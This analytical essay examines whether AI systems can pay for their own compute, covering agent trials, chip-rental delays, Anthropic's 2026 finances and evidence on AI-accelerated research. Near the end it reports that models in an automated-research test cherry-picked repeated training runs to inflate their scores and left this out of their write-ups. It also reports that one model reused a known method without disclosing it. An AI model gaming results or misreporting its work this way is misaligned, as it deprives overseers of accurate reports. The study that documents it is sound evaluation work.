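In Project Vend, Claude ran an office shop in 2025 for customers in the same building. It still lost money, partly through poor business judgement, as it sold some goods for less than it had paid and gave discounts to employees who asked. However, that was a much older model. Luna's shop in San Francisco avoids more of the obstacles, since customers can walk in and the staff can do what Luna can't. A year of such a shop's accounts, including wages and model fees, would be a much better test than three days of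 sending emails.

An agent that sells through an established platform may already have earned more than its computing cost, on a small scale. The blogging agent that Qu and colleagues cite earned about ten cents a post. At $10 for a million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, the text of a 1,000-word post would cost little more than a cent. Research and discarded drafts would add to that, but the agent could have used several times as many tokens and still made a profit. The agent only had to write, because the platform supplied the readers and handled the payments.

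### Skill, customers and trust

Better models should fix many of the failures in these trials. In Scale AI's analysis of the first freelance attempts, 46% of the failures involved poor quality and 36% involved incomplete or badly formed work, with some projects failing in both ways. The agent in charge of the iPhone app didn't notice that its browser had used up the computer's memory, which froze its work for three hours. It also changed the app's price six times in its last 12 hours.

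Other obstacles depend less on skill. Bottleneck Labs opened bank accounts for its agents because they had no legal identity, but an AI acting without permission would have nobody to do this for it. Getting past checks for automated visitors depends partly on skill. An agent that used a computer more like a person would pass more of them, but websites could make the checks stricter.

The job seekers who complained about spam had not yet seen any of the agent's work, so better work would not have changed their minds. An agent with a good reputation could charge more and spend less on finding clients, but it would first need many satisfied clients.

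Finding clients can cost more than doing the work. In the seven-model trial, model fees came to about $1 per email, although those fees also covered building websites and products. If one email in 100 won a project like those in the Remote Labor Index, the agent would spend $100 to win each project. Fable 5 would earn at most $95 per project on average, before paying for the work itself. If one email in ten won a project, winning each one would cost $10.

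### What people add

Developers earn billions of dollars from the same models when people direct them. In August 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos reported that one in five American workers said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. The tests above help explain how AI can be useful to these workers and still fail to pay for its own computing power.

A person who uses AI at work usually already has an employer or clients, bank accounts and a reputation. They know what the client wants, choose tasks that the model does well and correct its mistakes before anyone else sees them. They also pay for the model whether or not it succeeds, so a developer that charges by the token is paid even for failed attempts. An agent working on its own has to cover the cost of its failures itself.

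An average freelance project pays $600 for 29 hours of work, or about $21 an hour. If an AI draft costs $50 and a freelancer can make it acceptable in ten hours, the draft saves 19 hours of work, worth about $390, or nearly eight times its cost. If the agent submitted the same draft without the freelancer's edits, the client might reject it and pay nothing.

The weak conversion is therefore from work to money, especially when the agent has to find its own clients and judge its own work. The conversion from computing power to work is improving quickly, but this helps little while the results fall just short of what a client will accept. A company with human staff already has much of what it needs to turn work into money, so its loop gain can't be inferred from the failures of agents working alone.

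An agent that controlled its own money might also be able to buy the missing help. If it spent $150 on Fable 5 and paid a freelancer about $207 for ten hours of corrections, it would spend about $357 on a project that paid $600, a yield of about 1.7. The agent would still have to win the project, and the freelancer might deal with the client directly.

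## Evidence on how fast the hardware and software loops turn

Agents working alone struggle to sell what they make, but AI developers already earn billions of dollars from their models and spend the money on more computing power. For these companies, the four views differ on which loop grows fastest and how soon it reaches a limit. The hardware loops depend first on how long it takes to turn money into running chips.

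### From money to running chips

The quickest way to get computing power is to rent chips that are already running. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic had agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It would pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on computing power in all of 2025. Colossus 1 was already running, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for construction. Buyers may still have to wait for a large group of chips to become free. In November, for example, they could reserve 20,000 chips at once for February.

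CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware began earning income about three months after delivery. By late 2025, it had cut this to weeks. The lag between sale and use can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker buys the chips, before they are delivered to a company like CoreWeave. Epoch AI therefore considers lags of three and six months. Suppliers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them would have been running with a three-month lag, and about 12 million with a six-month lag. When the stock of chips triples every year, even a short lag means that a large share of them are not yet in use.

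New data centres take longer. In April 2026, Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of additional capacity. Amazon aimed to have one gigawatt of its Trainium chips running by the end of the year, about eight months later, with the rest of the capacity arriving over several years. Eight months probably understates the time needed to build on an empty site, because a large supplier will already have had projects under way when it signed.

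| Way of getting more running chips | Delay |
|---|---|
| Rent chips that are already running | Little, or about three months for a large group in November 2026 |
| Install delivered chips in a building with power | Weeks to three months |
| Buy chips and wait for delivery and installation | Three to six months |
| Have a supplier expand its data centres | About eight months for the first gigawatt, several years for the rest |
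| Build a chip factory | Years, by Forethought's estimate |

### How fast a building loop could grow

A rough calculation shows how these delays affect a company that owns its chips. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, as in the *GATE* model, and its share of the building, network and power equipment costs another $20,000. At $3.49 an hour, the rental price in the *Athanor* campaign, the chip would bring in about $30,600 a year. If electricity, staff and idle hours cost $5,600, $25,000 is left. Suppose also that 30% of the chips wear out or become obsolete each year, again as in *GATE*.

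Each dollar invested then brings in money at a rate of 50 cents a year at first, and the rate falls by 30% a year. If a is the initial rate, δ the rate of decline and D the delay before the first income, the growth rate r satisfies:

a × e^(−rD) / (r + δ) = 1

Here δ is 0.357 a year, which corresponds to losing 30% a year. The table compares a three-month delay for a company that already has a powered building with a 21-month delay for one that must first build a site and connect it to the grid, which is assumed to take 18 months. It also compares renting out the chips with using them for AI work that sells for twice as much.

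| What the company sells | Eventual return per dollar | Doubling time with a 3-month delay | Doubling time with a 21-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | $1.40 | 5.4 years | 8.8 years |
| AI work at twice the price | $3.12 | 14 months | 28 months |

The eventual return on AI work is close to the threefold gain of the earlier building loop, which doubled every 11.4 months. That doubling time assumes all the money came back after 18 months. Here, the average dollar comes back 2.8 years after the chips start running, so growth is slower. Faster construction helps, but the owner still has to wait for most of the income.

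A company that could sell AI work for twice the price of computing time would grow much faster by renting chips than by building, since it could double its money in each short round. It would have reason to build mainly when it couldn't rent enough chips or when owning them was much cheaper.

### Companies that rent what others build

The leading AI developers mostly leave the slow hardware loop to other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which pay for the chips and buildings and wait for the income.

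The suppliers want some assurance before they build. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power had reached $895.4 billion by its updated filing in November. That is about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter pace. A developer with such contracts can complete each round of the loop quickly by renting computing power, but only while its customers keep buying.

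Under this arrangement, an AI developer's accounts show how well it turns computing power into sales, while the cost and delay of construction appear in its suppliers' accounts. The developer's growth can therefore look quick and cheap even when the whole chain is slow and expensive.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 1,127% more than a year before, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Most of this came from customers who pay for the tokens its models process. Revenue therefore doubled every 3.3 months on average over that year.

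The growth slowed during 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and was approaching $45 billion by May. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so the doubling time had lengthened from less than two months to about five. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reported the slowdown.

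Anthropic's spending on computing power also grew quickly, reportedly from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Reports suggested that its 2025 spending was a little over 40% of OpenAI's $16 billion, which would make the second-quarter bill close to the total for that year. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term computing power.

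Without the cost of the short-term computing power, Anthropic would have made a large profit on the same revenue, but it probably needed that computing power to earn the revenue. A company that rents chips in a hurry pays more for each one, but may still be better off than if it turned customers away.

Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter. The earlier comparison between $141 billion of investment and $3.9 billion of cash flow gives a very different impression because it compares all the money the company had ever raised with what was left over from half a year of sales. Together, the two comparisons show that customers had begun to pay for Anthropic's current operations but had supplied only a little of the spare money it could use to expand.

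The 97% also mixes two loops, because it combines the cost of serving customers with the cost of research meant to produce better models later. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If half of Anthropic's costs were also for research, its revenue would be about 1.9 times the cost of serving customers. The loop from computing power to sales would then be quite profitable, and the company would be spending the surplus on the software loop.

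Developers can't easily cut research, though. As GPT-5's short lead showed, a developer that stopped improving its models could keep its surplus only until customers found something better. The long-run gain is probably between the two figures.

### Growing before the loop pays

Outside investment lets a loop grow even if its gain, G, is below 1. If a company gets back G dollars for each dollar it spends in a quarter, and investors add another s dollars for each dollar spent, its spending next quarter can be G + s times as large. With G at 0.97 and s at 0.50, spending grows by 47% a quarter, or almost fivefold a year. Without the investors, it would shrink by 3% a quarter.

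After two years of this, a company that began by spending $1 billion a quarter would be spending almost $22 billion a quarter. It would have grown as fast as a company with an excellent loop, but about $22 billion from outside investors would have funded that growth.

Investors may do this because they expect the gain to rise. A larger developer can spread the cost of training a model over more customers and may get better prices from suppliers. If the gain in the example rose to 1.17, the company could grow by 17% a quarter on its own, from a base 22 times its original size. The company would start to shrink as soon as investors stopped funding it if the gain stayed at 0.97.

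Industry-wide revenue figures need similar care. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) gives the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share increased, even if each company had kept to its old pace. This is good evidence for part of the best-route view, since the fastest-growing company gradually determines the growth of the group, but it doesn't show that any one company's loop was getting faster.

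### How fast the world's computing power grows

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can use, which gives the clearest record of growth at a single developer. Its capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over the same period. More electricity accounts for a factor of about 9.5, and better chips for a factor of about 1.8. A developer short of electricity can therefore get part of its growth by replacing old chips.

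The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five leading American developers at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
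| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the world's running AI chips if 16 million were running. If installation took six months and only 12 million were running, the share would be 51%. The installation delay therefore affects how soon the leading developers will run out of chips to take from others.

The growth of these companies' computing power will then be tied to the world's, as Epoch AI pointed out, but at 2025 rates this alone would slow them only modestly. A company that grows fourfold a year doubles its computing power every six months, while the world's stock, which tripled in 2025, doubles every 7.6 months at that rate. A slowdown in the world's growth is a larger danger for these companies.

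Spending by the large cloud companies has been rising by about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If both trends continued, the computing power added each year would be about 2.2 times the amount added the year before. Over time, the total stock would approach the same growth rate and double every 10 or 11 months.

Even the 70% may be hard to maintain, because the large cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on construction and chips. If spending stopped rising but chips kept improving, the stock of computing power would still grow by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. The scarcest step would therefore slow growth over several years instead of stopping it at once.

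### When demand could use up the chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of AI output with demand for it. The researchers estimated how many tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, a large model with public weights. They tested their calculation against 111 measurements and adjusted it to match. The chips they counted make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

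The chips' output speed depends heavily on the length of the input. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to how an agent works on a large project, they could produce only about 500 million. Long inputs take up memory and require the chips to move more data for each output token.

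Epoch AI estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. It expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, while available indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, have been growing about tenfold a year. The dates in the table come from the earlier formula for the time until a step fills, counted from the end of 2025.

| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Supply per second | Time until full, low demand | Time until full, high demand |
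|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 4.5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | Already full |

These dates are very uncertain because nobody knows how large the models behind current demand are, and more efficient models could serve more customers with the same chips. Tenfold growth can't continue for long unless customers find that much more useful work for AI. Rental prices fell in November 2026, which suggests that supply can catch up, at least temporarily and for smaller groups of chips.

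The differences between the rows are more informative than the exact dates. Agents working on long projects will run short of computing power well before people asking a chatbot brief questions do. Counting chips in H100 equivalents, the usual method, can hide this difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that an H100 equivalent measures the peak number of simple calculations a chip can perform, not how quickly the chip can move data in and out of memory.

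### Measuring the software loop at Anthropic

The software loop doesn't require persuading customers, and a round can take as little as about three months, the time Forethought allows for training a new model. The best public evidence on the loop's speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on it. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied test scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and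 how employees used AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

According to one analysis, Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

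METR tentatively judges that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, making its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other developers do.

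Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make the single-jump explanation less likely. This matters for a loop because a faster pace keeps adding to what a company has, while a single jump adds to it only once.

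Another reason for caution is that a doubling in pace can come from a new method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers a longer record, found that the best scores across all developers began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and it came well before AI could do much AI research. METR considered more than test scores when it attributed the latest change to AI, but readers can't check this part of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

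The speed-up surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

### Training runs and the rest of the research

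*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a second measure of Anthropic's progress, pretraining loss. This is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's record of falling loss after OpenAI's chief scientist had done the same. Both are interested in using loss to set limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

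Loss has the advantage that training on particular test questions in the second stage can't improve it, but it also misses everything a model learns in that stage, including much of its skill at science and programming. It therefore can't replace METR's index, which covers the finished model.

Kaplan also writes that better methods have contributed more than computing power to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 can perform up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at low precision. If chips ran at 40% of that speed, Anthropic could have completed a training run of that size in about 30 hours with the computing power it had at the end of 2025. At the higher precision that some training needs, it would have taken two or three days.

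The final training run is therefore a small part of how a leading developer uses its chips. Epoch AI's work on OpenAI's spending also found that most of the company's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other research instead of final training runs. If the software loop needs more hardware, it will probably need it to find better methods rather than to apply them. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

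### How much faster the researchers must have become

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what it would take for AI to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training computing power. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve by more than twice the old rate for the total to double.
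2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power. If both are equally important and experiments don't increase, labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to maintain the new pace.

For the first step, let s be the share of past progress that came from better methods. Doubling the overall pace of progress then requires methods to improve (1 + s)/s times as fast. This factor is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Allowing for some uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Squaring that range gives four to nine times as much labour, and the third step raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

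Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes, which is much more useful than having ten times as many colleagues. As the models improve, they should speed up their developers even more, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The third step is also a reason to doubt that extrapolation. If good ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to become ever more helpful just to keep progress at twice its old pace. One year of faster progress shows that AI's help has grown enough so far, but not that it will keep growing faster than the difficulty of the problems.

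The staff's own estimate adds little support, because people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. Also, a task that takes a tenth of the time with the tool may be one they would otherwise have skipped.

### Whether the speed-up needed more chips

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) questions Cotra's second step. If AI makes researchers more productive, each additional experiment becomes more valuable, so a company has good reason to buy more computing power for research. Some of the acceleration would then come from the extra computing power.

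Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With a fixed number of chips, labour would have to rise 5.3-fold to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If computing power for research rose together with labour, both would need to rise only 2.5-fold, and labour would account for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale and chips for the rest. Multiplying this 55% by the 80% of the acceleration that METR estimates AI caused gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is less than half.

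The argument is about chips for experiments, so it doesn't contradict METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster. It shows that Anthropic would have wanted to add as many of those chips as Tadepalli supposes, but not that it did.

OpenAI's figures show how large such an increase can be. Its total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the share it used for research fell to about half. Even if it had used every chip for research in 2024, its research computing power would have about doubled. The actual increase must have been larger, because OpenAI was also serving hundreds of millions of users in 2024.

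The disagreement also affects how to interpret Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, one of which implied that researchers can easily do without more chips and the other that they hardly can. If AI more than doubled the speed of software progress without a matching increase in experiments, the second estimate must be wrong. In the earlier example of a laboratory with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI work could only double output. But if the chips for experiments increased as fast as the AI work did, METR's result would fit almost any elasticity.

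Better data on how developers use their chips would help settle this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate computing power and how much of their research is done by AI. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

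Under Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much labour with the same chips makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast. Tripling the research chips as well raises this to 5.8 times. A company that splits its chips evenly between research and serving customers could speed up software progress by 37% by moving them all to research. The software loop could run without customers for a time, but the company would have nothing left to sell and would still have to pay for its chips.

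### When AI has to do the research alone

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic researchers saw signs that it might soon. Owen and Bye (2026) tested this more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published but the models had never seen. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes.

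The agents had to do the whole project themselves, from the first idea to the final analysis. Each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, which would cost about $10,500 at $3.49 an hour. The measure of success was each new method's improvement over a strong existing one, compared with the human method's improvement.

By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from changes outside the task. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye estimated 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

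Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs, which vary somewhat by chance, and picking out good results. The best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average. Both models' recorded reasoning included the fact that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only briefly, and Sol's did not mention them.

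Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 matched the human researchers' method, although both had probably seen the paper describing it in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among the models by partly reconstructing the method, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up after several failed experiments. These models therefore had difficulty carrying out a good idea even when they didn't have to come up with it.

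This is only one task, and failing to rediscover one method doesn't rule out finding others. The human result is also a demanding standard, since researchers publish the ideas that worked, not the many that failed. Owen and Bye report that recent models score far better than those of a year ago, and today's best models are newer than any they tested.

The two sets of evidence are compatible. At Anthropic, people choose the problems, notice misleading results and decide which experiments get more chips. AI can save them a great deal of time on the rest. An agent working alone has to make those decisions itself, and an inflated result can send its next experiments in the wrong direction. The software loop is already speeding up at a company with human researchers, but an AI system without them can't yet rely on that speedup.

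That could change quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's work, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how well that analysis addresses the supply of chips for experiments.

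### The loops compared

| Loop | Time for a round | Evidence on gain | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental loop, agent alone | Days to about a month | No outside revenue in Bottleneck Labs' trials, and close to break-even on freelance projects if somebody else finds the clients | Finding customers |
| Rental loop, AI company | Weeks to about three months when chips are available | Anthropic's revenue covered 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026, research included | The world's supply of running chips, which tripled in 2025 |
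| Building loop | Three months to about two years before the first income, then several years to collect it | $1.40 to $3.12 per dollar in the example above | Money for construction, then the time needed to build |
| Software loop, company with human researchers | About three months to train a model | Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about 1.9 times as fast as before | Probably chips for experiments |
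| Software loop, AI alone | Unknown | At most 15% of a human method's gain in Owen and Bye's main test | Skill at carrying out and judging research |
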